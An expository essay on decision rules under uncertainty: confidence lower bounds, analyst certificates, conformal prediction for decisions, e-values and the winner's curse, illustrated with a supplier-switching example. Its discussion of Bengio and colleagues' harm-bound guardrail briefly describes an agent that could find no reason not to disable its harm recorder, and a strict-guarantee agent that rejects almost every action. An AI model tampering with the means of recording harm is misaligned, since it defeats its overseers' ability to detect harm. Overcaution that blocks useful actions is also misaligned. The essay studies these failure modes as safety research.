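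For a single normal estimate, such priors could have a density proportional to e^(kθ), which is flat when k is zero and favours low values when k is negative. The total probability is infinite, but the posterior is an ordinary normal distribution with mean y + k·s². This mean equals the 95% lower bound if k = −1.645/s, which for the supplier is about −1.1. Under that prior, any given saving is a third as plausible as a saving one dollar lower. An agent that admits every k between −1.1 and 1.1 has posterior means from −0.47 to 4.47.

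However, if more trial orders reduce the standard error to 0.5, the prior that matches the 95% bound has k = −3.3, and each dollar now changes the plausibility by a factor of 27. To keep the confidence level at 95%, the agent has to admit more extreme priors as its data improve, which is hard to accept if the priors are meant to describe what it believed before it saw any data. If the set of priors stayed fixed, the matching confidence level would fall as the data became more precise, just as it would with a single prior. So a set of priors can justify some lower bound for a particular decision, but not the same confidence level for every decision.

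### Matching confidence to the stakes

The economist Brian Hill's reason for varying the level, in *Confidence and decision* (2013), builds on the maxim that the larger the stakes in a decision, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may play a part. He represents an agent's beliefs by a confidence ranking, which Hill (2022) describes as a nested family of sets of probability distributions. The stakes determine which set the agent uses. A small set expresses many firm judgements, each held with little confidence, while a large set expresses only judgements the agent is very sure of.

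Confidence bounds at different levels are nested in the same way. For the supplier, the bound is 2.0 at the 50% level, 0.08 at 90%, −0.47 at 95% and −1.49 at 99%. Combined with worst-case choice, Hill's maxim would let the firm sign a contract for a hundred orders because the 90% bound is positive, and refuse one for a hundred thousand because the 99% bound is negative. At the lowest stakes, the agent could follow the estimate rule. Varying the level with the stakes answers the earlier complaint that α doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. It also departs from both expected utility and maxmin, under which multiplying all gains and losses by the same positive number never changes the choice.

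*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) applies the idea to incomparable options. A person's preferences are indeterminate if and only if her confidence in the relevant beliefs falls short of what the stakes require. She may then choose using only the beliefs in which she is confident enough, much as an agent does under the lower-bound rule. Hill allows for several notions of stakes, and the choice among them matters. If the firm judged each order separately, it would treat a contract for a hundred thousand orders as a hundred thousand trivial decisions, all of which would pass at the 90% level. The agent therefore has to count the stakes of connected decisions together.

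### Certificates

Andrews and Chen start from what an analyst can promise rather than what the agent believes. The analyst sees the data, recommends an action and states an upper limit R on its loss. R is a certificate if, whatever the true state of the world, the actual loss is at most R with probability at least 1 − α. In the supplier decision, loss can be the negative of utility, so −R is a lower bound on the utility of whatever the analyst recommends. At the 90% level, the analyst can recommend switching and certify a saving of at least 0.08 per order. At the 95% level, the best recommendation is to stay, with a certified utility of zero.

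An analyst with a valid confidence set can always certify an upper bound on an action's loss by computing the action's worst loss over the set. If the set contains the true parameter θ, the actual loss can't exceed that bound. The action with the smallest worst-case loss has the tightest bound obtainable from the set.

Andrews and Chen prove that worst-case choice over some confidence set is enough for anyone who wants tight certificates. Suppose another method recommends an action and certifies, with probability 1 − α, that it loses at most R. The values of θ at which the action would lose at most R form a set that contains the true θ whenever the certificate holds, so it is a valid confidence set. The recommended action loses at most R over this set, so the action with the smallest worst-case loss there also has a worst-case loss of at most R. (When no action attains the minimum exactly,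 the result holds up to an arbitrarily small margin.) The theorem determines which confidence set to use only in simple cases. When there is a single θ and higher values are always better, the most accurate lower bound gives the tightest certificate, and for normal data that bound is y − z·s.

The result also affects the choice among several actions. Suppose one supplier has an estimated saving of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5, another has an estimated saving of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.5, and the errors are independent. Lower bounds that hold for both suppliers at once with 95% probability use z = 1.95 and are −0.93 and 0.82, respectively. An analyst can therefore certify a saving of at least 0.82 by recommending the second supplier, which has the higher bound, but only −0.93 by recommending the first, which has the higher estimate. Andrews and Chen find the same kind of reversal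 in ranking in one of their comparisons of language models.

The worst case can cover more than sampling error. Andrews and Chen reanalyse Creating Moves to Opportunity, an experiment that helped low-income families in Seattle move to neighbourhoods where children tend to earn more as adults. The organisers used noisy estimates to choose about the top third of neighbourhoods to recommend. If families come from where voucher holders actually live and spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods, the 95% lower confidence bound on the average gain in the children's later income rank is 4.0 percentile points. But families might cluster in the worst of those neighbourhoods. Under the worst clustering, the bound stays positive only if families must spread over at least 45% of the recommended neighbourhoods. In the experiment, they settled in about 35%. If the worst case also covers where the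 families come from, the required figure rises to 80%. So at the same confidence level, whether the bound is positive depends on which patterns of movement the analyst rules out.

### The choice between utility and regret

Andrews and Chen's job training example illustrates the most important qualification to the case for the lower bound. The rule depends on the choice of loss, even when the data, the attitude to uncertainty and the method stay the same. If the loss is the negative of utility, minimizing the worst-case loss over the confidence set gives the lower-bound rule. If the loss is regret, minimizing the worst-case loss over the usual two-sided interval gives the estimate rule, as in the earlier comparison of worst-case regrets for the supplier.

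The results differ because the two measures treat the default differently. When the agent measures loss in utility, staying with the present supplier has zero loss in every state, so uncertainty can only count against switching. When it measures regret, uncertainty also counts against staying, because the firm may be giving up a large saving. The regret certificate is z·s − |y|, or zero if that is negative, with z now taken from the two-sided interval. For the supplier at the 90% level it is 0.47. The firm can switch and say with 90% confidence that it has given up no more than 47 cents per order compared with the right choice. If the estimate were 3.0, the certificate would be zero.

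So pessimism about the unknown justifies the lower-bound rule only if the agent also counts a missed gain as no loss when it looks for the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler build this assumption into their theory, and say that their result supports Abraham Wald's minimax-loss criterion, not Leonard Savage's minimax-regret criterion. The assumption fits a manager who must answer for every harmful change but not for missed opportunities, or a doctor whose first duty is not to injure, but it doesn't fit Claxton's health authority, which counts a patient's forgone benefit as much as a harm of the same size.

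### What a certificate is worth to the person who receives it

For a decision-maker who does measure losses against a safe default, Andrews and Chen work out how much protection a certificate gives. She has little knowledge of the data, or even of how the loss arises, and relies only on the certificate being valid. Losses lie between 0 and 1, the default has a known loss C, and she adopts the recommendation only if R is at most C. Her expected loss is then at most

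C + α(1 − C).

When the certificate holds, an adopted action loses at most R, which is no more than the default's loss, C. The certificate fails with probability at most α, and the action can then lose up to 1, which is 1 − C more than the default. The expected loss is therefore at most C + α(1 − C). With C = 0.3 and α = 0.05, this limit is 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.335. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces it to 0.307. Keeping α at 0.05 but adopting only a random half of the qualifying recommendations reduces it to 0.3175.

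If the scale from 0 to 1 represents a range of $10 per order, the default costs $3.00 and the limit is $3.35. The possible increase of 35 cents is much larger than the 1 cent that the 95% rule can lose on average when errors are normal and s = 1.5. The general limit allows for the supplier being the worst possible when the certificate fails, but with normal errors such a supplier would almost never pass. The calculation also requires a maximum loss, and Andrews and Chen develop another kind of certificate for losses that have no maximum.

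The limit is always above C, and never adopting anything guarantees exactly C, so a decision-maker who cared only about the worst case would ignore the analyst. But certificates are often much better than the default, which is a reason to listen. Andrews and Chen show that the expected loss is also at most α plus the average, across samples, of the smaller of R and C. If α is 0.05, C is 0.3, and R is 0.1 in half of all samples and above 0.3 in the rest, this bound is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which is less than C.

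Most people care about both the average and the worst case, so Andrews and Chen give the decision-maker a prior and let her minimise a weighted sum of her expected loss under the prior and her worst-case expected loss. They assume that she is fairly optimistic. When R equals C, she expects the action to lose less than C, and she would be indifferent only at some higher certificate, r_B. A pure Bayesian would adopt whenever R is below r_B. The best rule for the mixed objective is either never to adopt, or to follow these steps:

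- If R is at most C, adopt.
- If R is between C and r_B, adopt with probability t(1 − C)/(R − C), or with certainty if that is more than 1.
- If R is r_B or higher, keep the default.

The number t falls or stays the same as the worst case gets more weight. With C = 0.3, r_B = 0.6 and t = 0.1, she always adopts up to R = 0.37, half the time at R = 0.44 and about a third of the time at R = 0.5. At t = 0, her rule is the plain certificate threshold, which corresponds to the lower-bound rule. At the largest value of t, here 0.43, her rule is the Bayes rule.

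The lower-bound rule is therefore one end of a range. An optimistic agent that gives the prior some weight will usually adopt some actions whose certificates are slightly worse than the default, and one that gives it too little weight will adopt none. Andrews and Chen's results make the lower-bound rule a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the certificate much more than her own prior and will accept a small increase in the worst case, but they don't show that it is the best choice for everyone who is averse to ambiguity.

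### Bets that are refused separately but good together

An agent that judges each proposal separately by its worst case can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a bet pays 1 if it rains and −0.8 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the bet's expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.26, so the agent refuses it. The agent also refuses the opposite bet, which pays 1 if it stays dry and −0.8 if it rains, because its lowest expected value is also −0.26. Taking both bets would guarantee a gain of 0.2.

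Walley's theory contains part of the answer. One of his axioms is that the lower prevision of a sum is at least the sum of the lower previsions, and here it is much greater, at 0.2 compared with −0.52. An agent that sees both bets at once should evaluate them together and take both, and must not apply the rule to each bet as if the other did not exist.

The difficulty returns if the bets arrive one after the other. A maxmin agent that foresees the second bet can still collect the 0.2. Once it holds the first bet, its worst case is −0.26, and adding the second raises that to a certain 0.2. It therefore knows that it will accept the second, so it can safely accept the first. Bewley's agent refuses both. Even if it already held the first bet, the second would have a negative expected value at some admissible probabilities, so inertia would make the agent refuse it. Foreseeing this, the agent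 refuses the first as well. Bewley acknowledges that in some decision problems every plan that satisfies inertia is worse than some other plan under all admissible probabilities, and the rain bets are such a case.

He also gives an example of a person who borrows against an uncertain income and has a small chance of being offered insurance later. Under every admissible probability, borrowing a little more and buying the insurance if it is offered is better than ignoring the possible offer. Inertia is thus a policy for unforeseen proposals, and an agent that expects related proposals needs a plan that covers all of them.

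### A hundred suppliers

The second problem, which doesn't require opposite bets, is that the rule can refuse every decision in a set even when the lower bound on their total saving is positive. Suppose the firm faces a hundred decisions like the one about the supplier, each for a different product, with an estimated saving of 2.0 and a standard error of 1.5. Each 95% lower bound is −0.47, so the firm refuses all hundred. But if the errors are independent, the total saving for one order of each product has an estimate of 200 and a standard error of 1.5 × √100 = 15. Its 95% lower bound is 200 − 1.645 × 15, or about 175, and even its 99.9% bound is about 154. With just two such decisions, the 95% bound on the total is already positive, at 4 − 1.645 × 2.12 = 0.51.

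A theorem of Bewley's might serve as a reply. He proves that if proposals are independent, there is a plan that satisfies inertia and that no other plan beats under every admissible belief. Proposals are independent in his sense if any admissible belief about one can be combined with any admissible beliefs about the others. The set of admissible beliefs then includes the belief that all hundred suppliers are at their lower bounds. Under that belief, switching everywhere would lose 47 in total, and it is right to refuse them all.

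This reply works only if the belief belongs in the set, and it doesn't belong there when the uncertainty comes from independent sampling errors. Every supplier could be at its lower bound only if the average of the hundred estimates were too high by 2.47, more than 16 times its standard error of 0.15. An agent that uses its data to exclude values of θ below −0.47 for one supplier has far stronger grounds for excluding this combination. It should therefore compute a confidence bound for the total and decide on the suppliers as a group.

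The belief is more reasonable when the errors have a common source. If the same faulty accounting system produced all the estimates, they could all be too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the standard error of the total rises from 15 to about 107 and the 95% bound falls to about 25. If the correlation is above 0.65, the bound is negative, and grouping the decisions no longer helps.

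The estimates must also not have been chosen for being high. If a new supplier is no better than the old one, an estimate of 2.0 or more occurs about 9% of the time. A firm that looked at 1,100 worthless proposals and kept only those with estimates of at least 2.0 would keep about a hundred. The usual formula would put the lower bound on their total saving at 175 or more, although the true total is zero.

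Even a valid bound on the total supports the switches only as a group. With a flat prior, each new supplier has about a 9% chance of being worse than the present one, so around nine of the hundred switches would probably lose money. The firm can accept these losses because the gains on other products cover them. But a regulator deciding on a hundred drugs for different diseases has a reason to require evidence for each drug separately if it believes that a benefit to one group of patients cannot make up for harm to another.

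## What should the bound be a bound on?

A firm that switches suppliers for a hundred products relies on gains from some products to cover losses on others. It does the same across orders of a single product, because θ is an average over orders. If ten trial orders gave a standard error of 1.5 dollars, savings on individual orders have a standard deviation of about 4.7 dollars (1.5 × √10). Even if the firm knew that the average saving was exactly 2.0 dollars, with normally distributed savings about a third of its orders would cost more than before, and one in twenty would cost at least 5.8 dollars more. Further trial orders would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce this variation.

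An agent could therefore ask for a lower bound on the average utility of an action, a lower bound on the utility it will get on this occasion, or an upper bound on the probability of serious harm. An action can meet one of these requirements and fail another even when the agent knows every probability, so that there is no sampling error. The table shows three suppliers. The firm could require a positive average saving, a saving on a given order with probability at least 95%, or a chance of at most 1% of losing $50 or more on an order.

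| Supplier | Results per order | Average | Result reached or exceeded with 95% probability | Chance of losing $50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | saves 3 (90%), loses 5 (10%) | +2.20, passes | −5, fails | 0%, passes |
| B | saves 1 (97%), loses 50 (3%) | −0.53, fails | +1, passes | 3%, fails |
| C | saves 10 (98%), loses 100 (2%) | +7.80, passes | +10, passes | 2%, fails |

The harm test doesn't count small losses or the size of any gain, so it is the only test that a supplier who always costs a dollar more would pass. The outcome test doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of results are, so Supplier B would still pass it if the loss were 50 million dollars instead of 50. The average counts every result at its full size, but ordinary gains can offset rare disasters that the firm may not survive.

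Repetition strengthens the case for using the average. If orders are independent, a supplier with an average saving of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4.7 fails the outcome test on a single order, but the total saving on 16 orders has a 95% chance of being positive. Supplier B passes the test on every order, yet the firm would have about an 81% chance of losing money over a hundred orders. An agent that expects to repeat an action should therefore apply the outcome test to the total, or use the average.

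### A rare disaster

An average is hard to estimate when most of the possible harm comes from an event that the data probably don't contain. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 2,000 otherwise. Its average utility is 0.999 − 2, or about −1. In 200 independent trials, the probability of seeing no loss is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If the agent sees no loss, its estimate is 1 and its standard error is zero, so the normal formula gives a lower bound of 1 at every confidence level. An agent using a nominal 95% bound therefore approves this harmful action 82% of the time. It needs about 3,000 trials to reduce that rate to 5%.

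A bound that does not assume normal errors avoids this failure. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, requires only independent observations within a known range. For a range of width w and n trials, the 95% lower bound is the sample mean minus

w·√(ln 20 / 2n).

Here w is 2,001, so after 200 trials without a loss the bound is 1 − 173 = −172, and the agent refuses. But it would also refuse a perfectly safe action that gained 1 every time, until about 6 million trials had brought the margin below 1.

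The agent can do much better by counting every result other than a gain of 1 as the full loss of 2,000 and applying the exact bound for pass/fail data. After n trials without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a loss is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 200 such trials the bound is 1.5%, so the average could be as low as −29. The average is positive only if the probability of a loss is below 1 in 2,001, and about 6,000 trials without a loss are enough to show that.

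These valid bounds all rely on knowing that the action can't lose more than 2,000. Without any limit on the size or spread of losses, a loss too rare to appear in the sample could always be large enough to make the average negative. Bounding the outcome instead of the average doesn't solve the problem either, because the action gains 1 with probability 99.9% and so passes at the 95% or 99% level even if the agent knows all the probabilities.

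### Certifying the outcome of each decision

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study the outcome target for agents that use a predictive model. The agent sees the features of a case, such as a chest X-ray, and must act before it learns the true label, such as the diagnosis. A utility certificate is a number, computed from the features, that the realised utility meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The agent seeks a policy and a valid certificate that maximise the average certificate. For a single case with known probabilities, the best certificate for an action is a low quantile of its utility, known in finance as value at risk.

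The agent can use a prediction set, a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. It takes the action whose worst utility over the set is highest. In the X-ray experiment, doing nothing has a utility of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further testing has utilities of 4 and 8. If the set contains both "normal" and "COVID-19", testing has the best worst case, so the agent orders tests and certifies a utility of 4. An agent that maximises expected utility would do nothing if the patient were healthy with probability 70% and had COVID-19 with probability 30%, because doing nothing would have an expected utility of 7.0 and testing 5.2.

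Kiyani and colleagues prove that if coverage is all the agent knows about the probabilities, and α is below one half, this worst-case choice is the best policy against the least favourable distribution. They also prove that the agent loses nothing by working with prediction sets. Andrews and Chen note that the proof is essentially the same as that of their own theorem about certificates and confidence sets, with labels in place of values of θ. In Andrews and Chen's theorem θ is fixed and only the data vary, whereas in Kiyani and colleagues' result the label is random too.

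In practice the agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration:

1. For each case and each coverage level t, use the model's predicted probabilities to find the action with the highest utility that the agent can reach with probability t.
2. Choose the t that maximises this utility plus β·t, where β is a price for coverage that is the same in every case. The labels at which the chosen action reaches its utility form the prediction set.
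3. Use past cases with known labels to find the lowest β at which the sets contain the true label often enough. For a new case, do this with each possible label in turn, and keep the labels that fall inside their own set.
4. Take the action with the best worst case over the labels kept.

The guarantee holds if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An inaccurate model lowers the certificates but doesn't make them invalid.

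The probability in this guarantee is an average over cases, which is weaker than it may sound to a patient. With α = 0.05, a hospital could give the highest certificate to 5% of its patients and be wrong about all of them, provided it was right about everyone else. The objective can encourage this, because it counts a certificate in full whether or not the certificate is true. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that users may want guarantees that hold separately for each group of patients, each diagnosis or each chosen action.

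They tested Risk-Averse Calibration on a public collection of chest X-rays with four labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. It gave higher certificates at every α, and higher average utility, than worst-case choice with three other kinds of prediction set. An agent that maximised expected utility using calibrated predictions had the highest average utility, but it chose to take no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. At α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

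A second experiment used film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility of its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of zero. Worst-case choice is then the lower-bound rule applied to a single outcome, because the agent recommends a film only if every rating in the set is above 3 (a lowest rating of exactly 3 is a tie). At α = 0.05, the agent recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15%.

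These results show what an outcome bound can achieve, but they are not clear evidence that maximising expected utility is a mistake. By the stated utilities, the expected-utility agent made better decisions on average. Anyone who finds how it handles COVID-19 patients unacceptable probably thinks that leaving such a patient untreated is worse than the assigned utility of 0. In the example with a 30% chance of COVID-19, any utility below −6 for that outcome would make the expected-utility agent order tests too.

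### When the action changes the outcome

A hospital's decision doesn't affect whether a patient has COVID-19, but a shop's email may cause a customer to visit its website. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the theory to cases like the email, where the action can affect the outcome. It gives each action its own prediction set, and the agent again takes the action with the best worst case within its set.

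Even if each action's prediction set is valid, the set for the action the agent chooses may miss the outcome too often. Suppose there are two actions, and each one's set misses 5% of the time. If a set tends to look most attractive when it misses, the agent will tend to choose sets that miss, and its chosen set could miss up to 10% of the time. Zheng and Jin therefore require the chosen action's set to contain that action's outcome with probability at least 1 − α. They call this policy-coupled coverage, and prove that under it, optimising prediction sets again achieves the same average certificate as optimising policies and certificates directly.

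Their method separates the choice of action from the calibration of the sets. It fits a model of the outcomes of each action on one part of the data and uses a second part to choose the policy. On a third part, it keeps only the cases in which the recorded action matches the one the policy would have taken. It weights each case by the inverse of the probability of that action in the original data, so that cases with rarely taken actions are not underrepresented. In simulations with three actions and four outcomes, its coverage stayed close to the target, while the coverage of Risk-Averse Calibration, which ignores the effect of the action, fell slightly below it.

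Zheng and Jin also used data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. They assigned a utility of 0.90 to an email followed by a visit and 0.10 to an email without one. Sending no email had a utility of 0.40 if the customer stayed away and 0.25 if the customer visited anyway. Both methods approximately met their coverage targets, but the new one gave higher certificates. At low α, it more often predicted only "no visit" for customers who got no email, which raises the certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At higher α, it sent more emails.

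The outcome target still makes the agent very selective about emails. In this experiment, the methods sent an email only when the prediction set contained only a visit. By expected utility, an email to a customer who would otherwise stay away is worth sending if the chance of a visit is above 37.5%. For a shop that sends thousands of emails and cares about the total result, the average is the more sensible target.

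### Bounding the probability of harm

Some losses are so serious that an agent may want to limit their probability separately, without deciding how much ordinary gain would make up for them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose such a limit as a guardrail for AI systems. Before each action, the system estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high.

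The bound comes from a list of theories about how the world works, each of which assigns a probability to harm. The theories are like members of a committee in which one unknown member is correct. The majority can outvote that member, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. However, a committee with enough members will include someone who predicts disaster from almost anything, so the agent needs a way to exclude implausible theories.

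It does this by giving each theory a prior probability and using Bayes' rule to update it on the data, which gives a posterior probability. The simplest result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution and a countable list of distinct theories, including the true one, which has a positive prior probability. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to 1. After some finite amount of data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability predicted by one particular theory. That theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. However, the agent can't tell from the theorem when it has enough data.

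The more useful results allow the data to depend on earlier events, including the agent's own actions. With probability at least 1 − α, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below α times its prior probability. This is because the reciprocal of that posterior probability does not rise on average when the true theory generates the data. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α times its starting value.

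Bengio and colleagues use this fact to decide which theories to keep. The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction ρ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If ρ is less than α times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − α the true theory stays in the set at all times. When it does, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is a valid upper bound, for every action at every step.

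Suppose the firm has three theories about a supplier, which start with equal prior weight:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of a ruinous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| Under strain | 9% | 2% |
| Close to bankruptcy | 1% | 60% |

If the firm tolerated a 1% chance of failure, it would accept the supplier based on the average chance, which is 0.9%. For a 95% guarantee, ρ must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. At ρ = 0.016, the firm drops the bankruptcy theory and gets a bound of 2%, so it refuses. Suppose instead that it had started with a thousand equally weighted theories and the data had ruled out all but these three. Then ρ would have to be below 0.00005, so the firm would keep the bankruptcy theory and get a bound of 60%. The firm's current beliefs are the same in both cases, but the second bound is thirty times as high because the true theory had less prior weight.

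The guarantee therefore depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and it doesn't apply if the list omits that theory. But if the agent makes the list very long to be safe, each theory gets little weight, and the agent has to consider theories that the data have made very improbable. The agent also has to choose ρ without knowing which theory is true, so it needs a minimum for that theory's prior weight.

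An experiment by Bengio and colleagues illustrates how a strict guarantee can make an agent too cautious to earn much. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent had 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires ρ below about 1 in 20,000. With ρ close to zero, the agent rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. It rejected few actions and often caused explosions when ρ was close to 1. Intermediate values performed much like the simple posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, but don't provide the formal guarantee.

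The experiment also shows why limiting the risk of each action may not protect the agent over time. When the permitted probability of harm was 10% per action, even an agent that knew the true probabilities exploded often. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of the 25 steps would have about a 93% chance of exploding. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of safe behaviour might help.

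### Losses without a maximum

An ordinary 95% certificate limits the expected loss only if losses have a maximum. In the earlier example with a default cost of $3.00, the limit was $3.35 because costs spanned only $10. If the largest possible cost were $1,000, the limit would rise to about $53.

Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, uses e-values to build a certificate for such cases. Statisticians know e-values mainly from tests that stay valid when someone inspects the data repeatedly. An e-value against a possible state of the world is a non-negative number computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if that state is true. It resembles the payout from a one-dollar bet against the state, so a large value is evidence that the state is false.

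For each action, the agent divides the loss in each state by the e-value against that state, and R is the largest result. It then picks the action with the lowest R. In the true state, the loss divided by R is at most the e-value, so the average of that ratio is at most 1. If R is 5 in some sample, the actual loss can be much greater than 5, but across samples the loss can't often exceed R by a large factor.

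For example, suppose a contract costs 1 if the supplier is sound and 100 if it fails, and the data are 50 times as probable if it is sound. One way to get an e-value against a state is to divide the average probability of the data under a prior by their probability in that state. With equal prior weights, the e-values are 0.51 against "sound" and 25.5 against "fails". The certificate is the larger of 1/0.51 = 2.0 and 100/25.5 = 3.9, so it is 3.9. The Bayesian expected cost with the same prior is 2.9. Grünwald shows that this kind of e-value is always more pessimistic than Bayesian averaging with the same prior. In return, a badly chosen prior makes the certificate loose but not invalid. A prior that gave the supplier only a 1% chance of being sound would raise it to 67. The guarantee still assumes that the statistical model is correct.

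Andrews and Chen show that this certificate can limit the expected loss of an agent whose default has a known loss C. If the agent adopts only when R is at most C, its expected loss is at most 2C, even if losses have no upper limit. This is because the loss is never more than C times the larger of 1 and the ratio, and the larger of the two averages at most 2. If the default costs $3.00, the expected loss is at most $6.00. The ordinary 95% certificate gives a lower limit if the largest possible cost is below $63, and a higher one if it is above.

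*The E-measure* (2026) points out that the bound providing this protection is as loose as Markov's inequality, which uses only the average of a non-negative quantity. An e-value certificate of R guarantees with 95% probability only that the loss is below 20R. For choosing among 394 language models by users' ratings, Andrews and Chen report a regret certificate of 7.3 rating points from e-values, which converts to a 95% guarantee of 146 points. The ordinary 95% bound they report is 20.5 points.

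The factor of two also depends on where the loss scale starts, and the losses in this result can't be negative. If the default has a loss of zero, as it does when loss is the negative of utility, the limit 2C is zero and the result is useless. The agent has to measure total losses or regret instead. E-value certificates are therefore a safeguard for agents that could face enormous losses and whose default already has a positive loss, but they don't replace a lower bound on the gain from acting.

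### What the utility measure leaves out

These guarantees all concern the utility or harm that the agent measures. Suppose the new supplier's invoices are 2.0 dollars lower on average, but its late deliveries cost the firm 3.0 dollars per order that the invoices don't record. Switching then has a true utility of −1.0 per order. With ten trial orders, the agent approves the switch 38% of the time under the 95% rule. With a hundred, the standard error falls to 0.47 and the agent approves it more than 99% of the time. More data usually protect the agent from harmful actions, but here they make the mistake almost certain, because the bound approaches the average invoice saving rather than the true utility. At a stricter confidence level, the agent would need more orders before it approved the switch this often, but it would still end up doing so.

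A measure can easily leave something out. The outcome in the email experiment is a visit to the website, so an email that leads to a visit without a purchase still counts as a success worth 0.90. Kiyani and colleagues leave the effect of wrongly specified utilities to future work. They also suggest methods that would need only a ranking of the actions, for users who can't give numerical utilities.

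The agent can sometimes include its uncertainty about the measure in the bound. If the firm suspects that unrecorded delays cost between 0 and 4 dollars per order, it can subtract 4 from its lower bound on the invoice saving. It would then usually refuse this supplier however many invoices it collected. The firm can't get the figure of 4 from its invoices, so someone has to think of delays and judge the most they could cost.

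Bengio and colleagues describe a harder version of the problem. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works properly, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. An agent that considers only the most probable theory might choose the second and find no reason not to disable the recorder. If ρ is small enough, the agent keeps both theories. If the first theory also counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the agent has a reason to avoid tampering even once. That protection depends on having the right definition of harm among the agent's theories from the start, because the agent could not tell from the data that it was missing.

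## How reliable is the bound for the actions that are carried out?

A 95% lower confidence bound is above the true utility in at most 5% of samples, but this limit applies to a proposal that the agent picked without looking at its result. An agent with many proposals acts on the ones with high bounds. A bound can be high because the action is good or because the sample overestimated its utility, so overestimates and bounds above the true utility are both more common among the executed actions than among all proposals.

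Suppose the firm evaluates 20 suppliers, none of which would save it any money, and the errors in its estimates are independent. Each supplier fails the 95% rule with probability 0.95, so all 20 fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The firm therefore has a 64% chance of switching to at least one supplier that saves it nothing. With a standard error of 1.5 dollars, the highest of the 20 estimated savings is 2.80 dollars on average, although the true saving is zero. Economists call this tendency to overestimate the best-looking option the winner's curse.

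### False executions and the base rate

Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, of which 900 have a true utility of zero and 100 are each worth two standard errors. About 45 of the 900 pass the 95% rule, as do about 64 of the 100 good proposals, since each passes with probability Φ(2 − 1.645), or 64%. The agent therefore executes about 109 actions, and 45 of them, or 41%, are false executions. The lower bound exceeds the true utility for all 45 and for about 5 of the good actions, so a nominal 95% bound fails for 46% of the executed actions. The executed actions have an average estimated utility of 2.4 standard errors and an average true utility of 1.2.

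If p is the share of good proposals and w the probability that a good one passes, the expected number of false executions divided by the expected number of all executions is

α(1 − p) / (α(1 − p) + wp).

The share of executions that are false is 7% when 500 of the 1,000 proposals are good, and 89% when only 10 are. Larger samples reduce this share only up to a point, because an action with zero utility passes 5% of the time however precise the estimate is. Even if all 100 good proposals passed, 45 of the 900 zero-utility proposals would pass too, so 31% of executions would be false. The share is much lower if the bad proposals are clearly harmful. At the original sample size, if each of the 900 had a utility one standard error below zero, only about 4 would pass, and about 5% of executions would be false.

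### Bounds that hold for every proposal at once

The simplest remedy is to make all the bounds hold at once with probability 95%. Then it doesn't matter which proposals the agent picks or why. With 20 proposals, the agent can divide the permitted 5% error by 20 and compute each bound at an error level of 0.0025, which raises z from 1.645 to 2.81. The chance that any of the 20 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, or 5%, even if their errors are related. If the agent knows how the errors are related, it can usually get a slightly smaller z by simulating the largest of the 20 standardised errors many times and using its 95th percentile. Statisticians call this a max-t bound.

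The necessary z grows slowly with the number of proposals, reaching 3.89 for 1,000, but at that value only about 3 of the 100 good proposals in the earlier example would pass. The agent must also count every proposal whose results it looked at, including those it dropped early.

### A bound for the winner

An agent that will act on only one proposal doesn't need a bound for every loser. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed methods for this case in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Their conditional method corrects for how close the competition was. With independent errors, it works as follows:

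1. Pick the option with the highest estimate, y, and note the runner-up's estimate, r.
2. Treat y as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below r cut off, because the option would not have won with an estimate below r.
3. Take as the lower bound the value of θ at which this cut-off distribution would produce an estimate of y or more with probability α.

The bound is therefore the θ that solves

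(1 − Φ((y − θ)/s)) / (1 − Φ((r − θ)/s)) = α.

Suppose the winning supplier has an estimated saving of 4.0 with a standard error of 1.5, so its ordinary 95% bound is 1.53. If the only other supplier has an estimate of −2.0, the conditional bound is also 1.53, because a supplier so far ahead hardly needed luck to win. If the runner-up's estimate is 1.0, the conditional bound falls to 1.09, still slightly above the simultaneous bound of 1.07 for two suppliers. But if the runner-up's estimate is 3.7, the conditional bound is −18.5. If θ were far below the cut-off, a winning estimate would probably be only just above it, so the data barely limit how low θ might be.

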